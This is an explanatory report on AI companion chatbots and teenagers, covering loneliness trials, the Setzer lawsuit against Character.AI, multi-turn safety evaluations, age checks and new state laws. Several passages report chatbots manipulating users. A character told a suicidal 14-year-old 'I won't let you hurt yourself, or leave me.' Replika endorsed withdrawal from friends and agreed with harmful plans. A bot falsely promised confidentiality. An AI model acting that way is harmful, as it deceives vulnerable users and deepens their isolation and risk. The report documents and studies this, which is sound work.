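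This trial suggests that platforms could reduce attachment by making a chatbot somewhat less relationship-seeking, without measurably reducing the average adult's wellbeing over a month. Participants started with a version that was new to them, so the trial doesn't show whether companies could safely make the same change to a companion that someone already relies on.

### What 11- to 15-year-olds prefer

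Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested conversational style with young people. They recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15 (average 13). Parents gave consent and their children agreed to take part. The sample was unusually familiar with the technology, as 90% of the children had used ChatGPT and 58% had used a companion app.

Participants in the study read two short chatbot conversations, in random order, rather than chatting with a bot themselves. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, the chatbot responds kindly, and by the end the student plans to raise the problem with the group.

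In the relational version, the chatbot speaks as a friend with feelings. It says it hates what happened and is proud of the student, and adds, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, it says that AI doesn't experience feelings, that many students feel the same way, and that calmly describing a problem usually helps. The conversations are almost the same length, at 175 and 179 words.

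The researchers asked which chatbot the young people would want to use, and which one the parents would want for their child. These are the answers after leaving out people who wanted neither or weren't sure:

| Preferred style | Aged 11–15 | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Twenty-seven young people wanted neither chatbot, and four weren't sure. With them included, about 60% of the young people preferred the relational style. Parents were more cautious, but more than half of those in the comparison chose the relational style for their child.

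The young people also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Young readers appear to have found the transparent chatbot helpful, but probably somewhat less so than the other one. Kim and colleagues conclude that both styles seemed similarly helpful, because the difference wasn't statistically significant in their model. If that were right, companies could make chatbots more honest about their lack of feelings without making them less useful. But the gap in helpfulness is 0.41 points, larger than the 0.31-point gap in trust that the researchers do treat as real. The published averages and spreads suggest that a simple comparison would find a clear difference in helpfulness too. The researchers' model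 also adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender, which may explain why they found no significant difference.

We also can't tell how much of the difference came from the statement about feelings. The transparent chatbot is more formal and praises the student less, and the student's lines also differ between the two conversations. A chatbot could say that it has no feelings and still be funny, encourage the student and show interest in the details. Kim and colleagues recognise that tone and transparency are hard to separate, and suggest testing smaller changes one at a time.

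### Which young people preferred the relational style

Young people who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have more difficult relationships and more anxiety. The researchers used standard scales on which 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation. Parents reported on family and peer relationships and on depression, while the young people reported their own stress, anxiety and isolation.

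- Family relationships averaged 46.6 among those who preferred the relational style and 51.9 among those who preferred the transparent one.
- Anxiety averaged 51.3 and 44.9.
- Stress averaged 55.8 and 51.6, though this difference became less certain when the researchers adjusted for AI use or diagnoses.
- Peer relationships were about 4 points worse among those who preferred the relational style than among those who liked both equally. The difference from those who preferred the transparent style wasn't clear.

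Social isolation was slightly higher among those who preferred the relational chatbot, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Depression didn't clearly differ between groups, perhaps because parents don't always notice it.

Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. Those who preferred it were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent chatbot, but their average anxiety score of 51.3 is close to normal. The difference is mainly due to the group that preferred the transparent chatbot, who were unusually calm. There were only about 35 of them, so a few different answers could have changed the result noticeably.

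The study also can't show that anxiety or family trouble caused the preference, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign either. A child who has long confided in a warm chatbot might both prefer that style and have grown apart from their parents. Still, the result is a good reason to check separately how any change of style affects anxious young people. If they are most drawn to "I care", they may be most at risk of relying on it, and may also miss it most if a company removes it.

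### Why the trials seem to disagree

These trials had different results on whether companions reduce loneliness, mostly because the researchers measured loneliness at different times and compared the chatbot with different alternatives.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Very limited chatbot | Less lonely straight after |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Daily questionnaire | Less lonely after chats, with no build-up |
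| Li | 2 weeks | Journal or fellow student | Same as journal, worse than student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder chatbots | No clear difference in wellbeing |

Li told 404 Media that people feel better if you ask them right after a conversation, which is when De Freitas and colleagues asked. Her own trial measured loneliness after two weeks. Both results can be true, because a conversation can make someone feel better briefly without making them less lonely in the longer term. Both are also consistent with the link between chatbot use and later isolation that *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found over a year.

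What the companion is compared with matters about as much as the timing. A companion can easily do better than a chatbot that discusses only grammar and sums, but it is hard for one to do better than a fellow student who might become a friend. A teenager alone at midnight probably has neither. YouTube may be the closest match to their situation, and the only evidence on it is one 15-minute session with 37 people in the YouTube group.

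These experiments are hard to apply to isolated teenagers mainly because of who took part. Most participants were adults who hadn't sought out a companion, and many weren't particularly lonely. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, people in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues who were lonelier beforehand felt relief after using the chatbot. That is encouraging, but people who score unusually high on a questionnaire tend to score closer to average the next time, so researchers need to compare these participants with equally lonely people who didn't use a chatbot.

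### Could researchers run a trial with isolated teenagers?

None of the trials covered here assigned isolated teenagers to use a companion for weeks. The participants in the study by Kim and colleagues were the closest in age, but they read two conversations in a survey that took about 15 minutes. No trial randomly took a companion away from people who had chosen one, which would be the most direct test of what an age bar does.

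A trial that gave a companion to isolated 14-year-olds would be hard to justify. Ethics committees generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, and they set stricter limits as the risk rises above that of everyday life. A committee would have to consider the risks of self-harm, sexual content and dependence. It would also have to consider the effect of taking the companion away at the end of the trial from a lonely child who may have come to rely on it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, even adults from the general population became sadder as the end approached.

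Requiring parental permission also creates a scientific problem, because the trial may leave out some of the teenagers it was meant to help. A teenager who turns to a chatbot because of trouble at home may be unwilling to ask a parent to sign the form, or unable to get a signature.

Researchers could more easily justify a trial with teenagers who already use companions. They could randomly vary one feature, such as how strongly the character claims to care, or offer half the group a planned two-week break that anyone could end early. The trial would need a person whom participants could contact in a crisis, regular mood checks, and clear rules for stopping. Researchers could also promise every participant some form of human company, such as a peer-texting scheme like the one in Li's trial, which would probably help the isolated teenagers.

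Such a trial would still study milder cases than those that most worry parents and lawmakers, because researchers would have to exclude anyone in immediate danger. A few hundred participants would also be far too few to measure the risk of suicide, which is rare even among distressed teenagers.

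## Deaths, lawsuits and safety tests with simulated teenagers

Court records describe situations that ethics committees would not let researchers create, such as a distressed teenager talking to a companion chatbot for months without any adult knowing what they discuss. The best-documented case is Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after using Character.AI for ten months. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google.

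### What the family alleged

Most of the public details come from Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which gives one side's account and was never tested at trial. Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday, when its app store rating was 12 and over. By early summer he was withdrawn, spent more time alone in his bedroom and had quit a school basketball team. His school cited him six times for lateness because he couldn't wake up, and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in 2023 he started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version, using a card meant for school snacks.

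His parents noticed his tiredness and trouble at school and found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and advised less time on social media. Nobody saw his conversations on Character.AI. The therapist didn't know he used it, and his parents thought of such apps as a kind of game.

On 23 February 2024, after Sewell talked back to a teacher, his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't stop thinking about "Dany", a chatbot character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He tried to reach the character through his mother's Kindle and her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone, exchanged messages with the chatbot, and died shortly afterwards.

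### What the chat logs showed

Sewell talked mostly to *Game of Thrones* characters, using names such as Aegon and Daenero for himself. He also talked to a teacher character and one described as a licensed therapist. Some of the conversations were sexual, although Garcia alleged that he had mentioned his age in his chats. The Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest.

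The character's replies about suicide were inconsistent. In one exchange, which The Christian Post quotes from the lawsuit, it told him not to talk that way and added, "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." This reply was protective, but it treated leaving the chatbot as something to prevent, like self-harm. In another exchange, he expressed a doubt about going ahead, and the character replied that this was no reason not to. Garcia also alleged that the character kept bringing up suicide after he first mentioned it.

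In the final exchange, Sewell promised to come home to the character, and it urged him to do so. Neither mentioned death. A filter that scores each message separately for references to suicide might have found nothing to block, but a person who had read the earlier conversations would have been alarmed.

The logs are an imperfect record of what the model wrote, because Character.AI let users rewrite a character's replies. Some messages are labeled "edited". Garcia's lawyers pointed out that the originals might have been more harmful, but they might also have been milder. The lawyers believed the company had the original versions. An edit probably affects later replies too.

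In one journal entry, Sewell listed things he was grateful for, including "not being lonely" and his experiences with Daenerys, his chatbot companion. In another, he wrote that he couldn't go a day without her and that they both became depressed when apart. If he had filled out a loneliness questionnaire in those months, his answers might have suggested that the companion was helping him.

### The company's defence and the May 2025 ruling

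Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, relying mainly on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. In its motion, as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that users had a right to receive what the characters said, that product liability law didn't apply because Character.AI is a service, and that it had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a legal duty to him. In a statement carried by the Free Speech Center, the company said, "We care deeply about the safety of our users".

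In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to continue. When a defendant asks for dismissal this early, the judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they could support a legal claim. Conway therefore made no finding about why Sewell died.

Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' free speech rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, and left the question open for later in the case. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express ideas in the same way.

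Conway allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the app's design, including the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. Design and ideas are hard to separate in a chatbot, because the company's design choices shape every reply. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", but someone could argue the same about almost anything a chatbot writes.

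Conway also found that, if the allegations were true, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and had a duty to reduce it. She let a claim against Google proceed on the theory that it had knowingly helped. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother wasn't present.

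FIRE, a free-speech organisation, asked to support an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits, but warned that early wins like it might give families false hope.

### The settlement and the other lawsuits

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google before the case reached a jury, according to ABC 17 News. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms weren't immediately available. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the agreements as "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that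 the court had dismissed Garcia's case but given the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

The settlements are weak evidence of whether the allegations were true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won. The settlements also ended the cases before a higher court could rule on the questions about speech and product liability.

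The other lawsuits involve different kinds of harm. In Texas, the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence* (2024) concerns two minors identified as J.F. and B.R. and includes no wrongful-death claim. Families have also sued OpenAI after teenagers became attached to its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). In the same article, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, calls Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chat "a step in the right direction".

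Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general also accused the company of marketing its app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". They did so in a notice to the bankruptcy court, which hadn't ruled on whether the accusation was true. The company listed legal and regulatory difficulties among its reasons for filing for bankruptcy in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

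### What a single case can establish

If the logs are authentic, Sewell's case shows that a companion app could hold romantic and sexual conversations with a 14-year-old, and that a character could respond dangerously to suicidal thoughts. The fictional setting contributed to the failure by making the last messages ambiguous, and the adults who might have stepped in didn't know what to ask about.

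It is much harder to show that the chatbot caused his death. Garcia alleged that his mental health declined soon after he began using the app and that his problems at school started only then. That timing is consistent with harm, but many mental health problems begin at around 14, and a boy whose mood was already falling might have been more drawn to a companion. The sleepless nights could have been a cause of his depression, a symptom of it, or both. At a trial, experts for each side would have examined his medical history and the full logs, but they might still have been unable to say what would have happened without Character.AI.

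Sewell lost access to the companion five days before he died, and his journal describes how much this hurt. We can't conclude that losing access caused his death, for the same reasons we can't be sure the chatbot did. His parents were responding sensibly to what they knew. But the case is a good reason to watch a teenager closely in the days after they lose a companion they depend on, whether a parent or a company has taken it away.

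Lawsuits can't show how often such things happen, because most families never see the conversations and most of those who do won't sue. Meetali Jain, whose organisation helped bring Garcia's case, told Bloomberg Government that the suits had revealed "the tip of the iceberg". She may be right. Similarly, the reports of 30 students who credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts can't show how often chatbots help in this way.

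Deaths among users are hard to interpret because some teenagers would die by suicide whether or not they used a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. Among 2 million teenage users, about 100 would then die each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by a tenth, there would be about 10 more deaths, but nobody could tell from the individual stories which 10 they were. If it lowered the risk by a tenth, it would prevent about 10 deaths a year that would never appear in court cases.

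An independent team with access to a random sample of Character.AI's records could estimate how often minors mentioned suicide and what the characters replied. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the states say the company's data includes more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. But the chats are some of the most private things these teenagers ever wrote, and 42 attorneys general tried to stop the company from auctioning them, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

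### Testers who pose as users

Testers can look for failures without exposing a real teenager to them. Two American consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a Character.AI character that posed as a therapist. One of its messages included the line "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). This was false because the company stored the conversations and later offered them for sale.

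Jones also quotes an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks and incidents, which describes Character.AI chatbots engaging in "grooming, sexualized roleplay, and predatory behavior toward users posing as minors". This supports the allegations in the lawsuits, because people unconnected to Sewell encountered similar behaviour. But testers who look for a bad character among millions will probably find one. To measure how often the chatbots fail, researchers need to choose the scenarios in advance and count the good replies as well as the bad ones.

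### A test of Replika over many turns

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested AI companions with simulated users. They wrote descriptions of nine people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an incel identity (incels are men who blame women for their lack of a sexual relationship). A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then played each person. A second model checked whether each message fitted the character and the scenario, and sent weak ones back for rewriting. The simulated people weren't specifically teenagers, so the results apply to teenagers only indirectly.

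Each simulated user first had about 40 ordinary exchanges with Replika about childhood, hobbies and work, which matters because companion apps may treat new accounts differently from established ones. The user then went through nine scenarios, four written for that user's condition and five used for all users. The researchers set Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. They collected 1,674 pairs of messages, which GPT-5 labelled by type of reply and as harmful or not.

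Juneja and Lomidze report that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, although their breakdown by type of user adds up to 14.2%. Both figures include the friendly introductions. Judging from the published percentages, the introductions made up nearly a quarter of the messages, and about 18% of replies in the risky scenarios alone were harmful.

The differences between scenarios are more informative than the average:

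| What the simulated user talked about | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Compensating for eating | 62.5% |
| Using alcohol or drugs to cope with trauma | 56.2% |
| Risky sexual roleplay | 48.6% |
| Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Passive thoughts of suicide | 6.2% |
| Active thoughts of suicide | 0% |
| The four anxiety scenarios | 0% |

Replika did best when the danger was explicit. None of its 32 replies about active suicidal thoughts were harmful, though with so few replies the true rate could be several percent. It did much worse when a user described a harmful plan as self-discipline or a way of coping. It told a user who was withdrawing from friends, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." That reply may be the most relevant one in the study for an isolated teenager, and a crisis message triggered by the word "suicide" would not prevent it.

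Most of the harm came from Replika agreeing with users. Agreement makes people feel heard, but it is dangerous when they describe a plan to hurt themselves. The researchers classed 91% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring, and only 1.4% as setting a boundary. When users said they intended to do something risky, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful.

The overall rate is less certain than the pattern. GPT-5's safety labels matched the researchers' own on 86.8% of 250 pairs, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have matched about 85%. The labels also don't distinguish a mildly careless reply from a dangerous one.

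Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with the same users and scenarios and found that 35.7% of replies were harmful. The gap between the two apps is large, but Character.AI's characters differ so much from one another that a single figure can't describe all of them.

### Why a single question can miss the problem

Many safety tests send one message and judge one reply. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour such tests miss. They created 1,300 situations, each with a simulated user, a companion character and a kind of harm to look for, such as encouraging self-harm or controlling the user. Ten language models played the companion without being told that it was a test. The researchers ran each situation separately with one, three, five and seven replies, and another model judged whether the companion had behaved harmfully at any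 point. Its judgements agreed very closely with human ones.

On average, 9.8% of one-reply conversations were unsafe, compared with 19.7% of those with three replies, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. In the unsafe seven-reply conversations, only 16% of the failures appeared in the first reply, so testing that reply alone would have missed the other 84%.

It is tempting to conclude that companions become more dangerous as a conversation continues, but the figures don't show that. A longer conversation also has more replies that could go wrong. From the published shares we can estimate the risk of each reply in the seven-reply conversations, counting only those that were still safe:

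| Reply | Conversations that first became unsafe | Approximate risk per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 11.3% | 6% |
| 4–5 | 7.8% | 5% |
| 6–7 | 4.5% | 3% |

The risk of failure rises slightly after the first reply and then falls, probably in part because the weakest models fail early and the conversations that continue are mostly with stronger ones. Still, a fairly steady risk of about 5% per reply could produce the 28%. Even a small steady risk makes a failure likely over time for a teenager who exchanges hundreds of messages a day.

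The first reply also failed about half as often in the seven-reply conversations as in the one-reply tests (4.6% versus 9.8%). The simulated users may have pushed harder when they had only one message. If so, the result depends on how the tester paces the conversation as well as on the companion.

The choice of model made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 5% of seven-reply conversations, and the open model Qwen3-32B in 58%. Liao and colleagues tested models playing companions, not the apps, which add their own instructions and filters. But a company could evidently prevent many failures by choosing a safer model, before restricting what teenagers can do.

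Filters may help less with harms that depend on the relationship. Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, scored zero at identifying disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, even after the researchers gave it definitions of each. A version they trained on failures from their own test did much better on control, but still recognised disregard poorly. They trained and tested it on similar artificial conversations. It also improved on real companion chats, but its scores there were lower.

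### How closely the scripts resemble real use

Simulated users stay on risky subjects much more persistently than real ones. In the Replika test, the model playing the user had to stay on the risky subject for the whole scenario. Liao and colleagues instructed their simulated user to apply pressure, and chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for the role after it produced more failures than the alternatives. A real teenager might mention skipping meals once, then spend the next hour on an unrelated story.

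The failure rates describe what happens once a conversation has become risky. To estimate how often companions fail in everyday use, we would also need to know how often conversations become risky. If that happened on 1 evening in 100 and the companion failed 30% of the time, it would fail on 3 evenings in 1,000. Failures would then be rare for any one user but very common across a platform with millions of users.

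Real use could also be worse than the tests. Sewell's conversations lasted ten months, while these scenarios ended after at most 16 exchanges. Teenagers can choose characters that suit their mood, edit replies they dislike, and request a new reply when one is blocked. They also write in slang and hint at problems inside a story. The simulated users usually stated their problem in full sentences, which should make it easier for a chatbot to notice.

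Some of the worst conversations may also be missing, because Liao and colleagues left out any in which Google's safety filter stopped the simulated user from continuing.

These tests are most useful for comparing different companions under the same conditions, or the same companion before and after an update. A company that claims to have made its app safer for teenagers could publish the results of a fixed set of long conversations, including undramatic ones about withdrawing from friends. It would also need to test conversations involving ordinary roleplay or harmless sadness, because a chatbot that refused to discuss anything painful would score perfectly on both tests.

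## What platforms and laws now restrict

Character.AI first showed a helpline message to some users, and thirteen months later it stopped teenagers from chatting freely with its characters. It announced each step before any state law written for companion chatbots took effect. California now requires crisis messages and reminders to take breaks, while New York's legislature has voted to keep minors off companion chatbots.

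### From a crisis message to an age bar

Character.AI introduced the first measures in October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued the company. Users who wrote about suicide or self-harm now got a message with a helpline. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, the company also removed a group of characters it had flagged for breaking its rules and gave more prominence to its disclaimers that characters aren't real people. After an hour on the platform, users got a notice asking whether they wanted to keep going.

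In December 2024, Character.AI moved under-18s to a separate, more cautious model designed to avoid romance. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* also describes plans to tell parents how long their children spent on the platform and which characters they talked to most. These reports began in March 2025 as a weekly email. They leave out the messages, and parents receive them only if the teenager enters their address. Such an email could have told Sewell Setzer's parents that he was spending hours with a character called Daenerys, but only if he had signed them up.

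On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of the platform's 20 million users.

The company attributed the decision to news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. It said some of them had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is an important concession, because the company had spent the previous year improving its content controls. A perfect filter would stop a character from encouraging self-harm, but it wouldn't keep a teenager from staying up until 3 a.m. every night having pleasant conversations. However, the company's statement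 included no measurements of such effects, so the ban is poor evidence that open-ended chat harms teenagers. The company was also facing several lawsuits, which gave it a reason to act regardless of the evidence.

### What teenagers can still do on Character.AI

The company introduced "Stories" in place of chat, as TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, then chooses a premise or lets the software generate one. The story is illustrated, and the user's choices determine where it goes. Teenagers also kept other features, such as a feed of posts and tools for making images and video.

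A teenager could put Captain Mara in a Story and choose to stay on her ship, but couldn't tell her about a failed exam. This restriction removes most of the opportunity for both dangerous replies and comfort. It also takes a lot away from teenagers who came to write fiction, because they can only choose between plot turns instead of writing their own half of a scene.

Character.AI added further measures for all its users in 2026, including closer monitoring of conversations, more help for users who express thoughts of suicide, and a way to block other users (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

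The bar is a company policy, and the company is being sold. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and age checks, Bot Mutiny reported. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with an offer of more than $32 million. It has promised to maintain the company's safety standards, and no accounts of under-18s will transfer to it, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

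If the court approves these terms, teenagers will lose their existing accounts, including anything they have made in Stories. The announcement doesn't specify whether they can open new ones, or how long the new owner must keep the bar in place. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that companies should have legal duties towards young users instead of voluntary commitments. This sale illustrates why, since a new owner may have no interest in keeping the previous owner's promises.

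### How a platform decides who is a teenager

An age bar needs some way to identify teenagers who claim to be adults. For years Character.AI relied on the date of birth that users typed in, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns is easy to falsify. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, notes that someone can sign up as a 13- to 17-year-old without any check. This has little effect on the bar, because a user who admits to being 15 gets the restricted version anyway, but younger children could get in by claiming to be 13. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company alleges that it has no effective way to keep out under-13s.

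Character.AI introduced a two-stage age check with the bar. Software first uses login information, activity on the platform and signals from other companies to estimate whether a user is an adult. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that Character.AI expected this to be enough for most people. Anyone the software wrongly classes as a minor can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Persona deletes identity documents after a week, and Character.AI never sees them.

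There seems to be no public measurement of how many teenagers this system misses. The best general evidence is about a different method, which estimates age from a photograph of a face. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, tested six programs that do this. On one large set of visa photographs, the best was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program a decade earlier. A program with an average error of three years can tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Companies can allow for this by asking everyone who looks younger than, say, 23 for an identity document, which catches more teenagers but also inconveniences many more adults.

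Estimating age from behaviour may be harder still. When Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to identify teenagers from single Reddit posts, the model missed about a quarter of the teenagers. A platform has far more data on each user than a single post, so it should do better, but teenagers who want to keep using the platform have a reason to hide their age.

Even a fairly accurate system makes a lot of mistakes at this scale. Suppose that 2 million of 20 million users are under 18, and that the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. These error rates are invented, but they give the following result:

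| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adult |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 1.8 million | 0.2 million |
| Adult | 0.9 million | 17.1 million |

A third of the people flagged would be adults, who would have to prove their age or lose their chats. The 200,000 teenagers who were not flagged would be using the adult version, with weaker filters than they had before the ban. That number could be larger, because the 10% figure is probably based on the ages users gave.

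Such mistakes also affect the sale. If the system has classed a teenager as an adult, the teenager's account counts as an adult account in the sale and will presumably transfer to the new owner with its chats.

Those records show why age checks worry people who care about privacy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the company's data links each chat to a profile and an IP address, and includes risk scores for users the company flagged. Software that infers age from activity gives a company another reason to analyse and keep such data. The company replies that its buyer isn't a data broker and will run the platform, and that users' information has to move with the platform so they can keep their accounts.

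### Replika, Meta and ChatGPT

Replika's terms limit the app to adults. Luka tightened its age rules after Italy's 2023 order, but in May 2025 the same Italian authority announced a €5 million fine and found that the age checks still had defects. Juneja and Lomidze's tests showed that Replika's guardrails for adults remain fairly light, and the app has no gentler version for teenagers who get past the age check.

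In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access worldwide to the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant. Diallo (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the company planned a version for teenagers whose characters would stick to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. These characters would be much less likely to hold sexual conversations, but lonely teenagers might not find much companionship in them.

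OpenAI lets teenagers use its chatbot but restricts what it says to them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) expanded the rules that guide its models' behaviour to include principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which filters content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders. OpenAI automatically gives users a teen account if its software judges them to be under 18, according to Koh's *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* (2026), which calls for governments to make age checks compulsory.

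A teenager who has lost access to Character.AI can therefore still open ChatGPT and ask it to play Captain Mara, though how well that works depends on OpenAI's filters.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT could easily meet the definition, and SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies the law affects.

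Some duties cover users of any age. A company must tell people that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must warn that companions may be unsuitable for some minors. It can't operate a companion without a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts.

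When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that the chatbot is AI, even if this is obvious
- remind the user at least every three hours, during continuing interactions, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, or from directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct

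The law firm ZwillGen points out that these protections apply only when the company "knows" the user is a minor. Nothing in SB 243 requires the company to find out, so one that checks ages carefully takes on more duties than one that doesn't ask. The third duty covers images and direct encouragement but doesn't mention written romantic or sexual roleplay, the subject of most complaints about companions.

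The three-hour interval between reminders is also long. Character.AI's users spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, so someone with average use would never see the reminder. The company's own hourly notice was already stricter. The law also doesn't define a continuing interaction, so it is unclear whether a teenager who chats for five hours with a break for dinner must get a reminder.

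From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what procedures they use. These reports will be the first of their kind, but the counts will be hard to interpret. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had become better at detecting distress, or that it had started sending helpline numbers to users who weren't in distress, such as those discussing *Romeo and Juliet*. Companies don't have to report how many users they have or what happened after a referral. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

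Some child-protection groups opposed SB 243 as too weak. They preferred another California bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless a company could show that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243 because he was concerned that it could amount to a ban on minors using such tools.

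A New York law in effect since November 2025 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users of every age that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. In June 2026, the state's legislature passed S 9051, which prohibits companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation. Despite the article's headline, the bill still needed the governor's signature when the article was published.

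In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills about chatbots. AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026) reports that several states' chatbot safety laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Character.AI expects to complete its sale the day before, so the new owner may have to comply with those laws from the start.

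### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced its ban. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify ages by a more reliable method than a typed birth date and to tell all users that the chatbot isn't human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies that knowingly provide minors with companions that produce sexual content.

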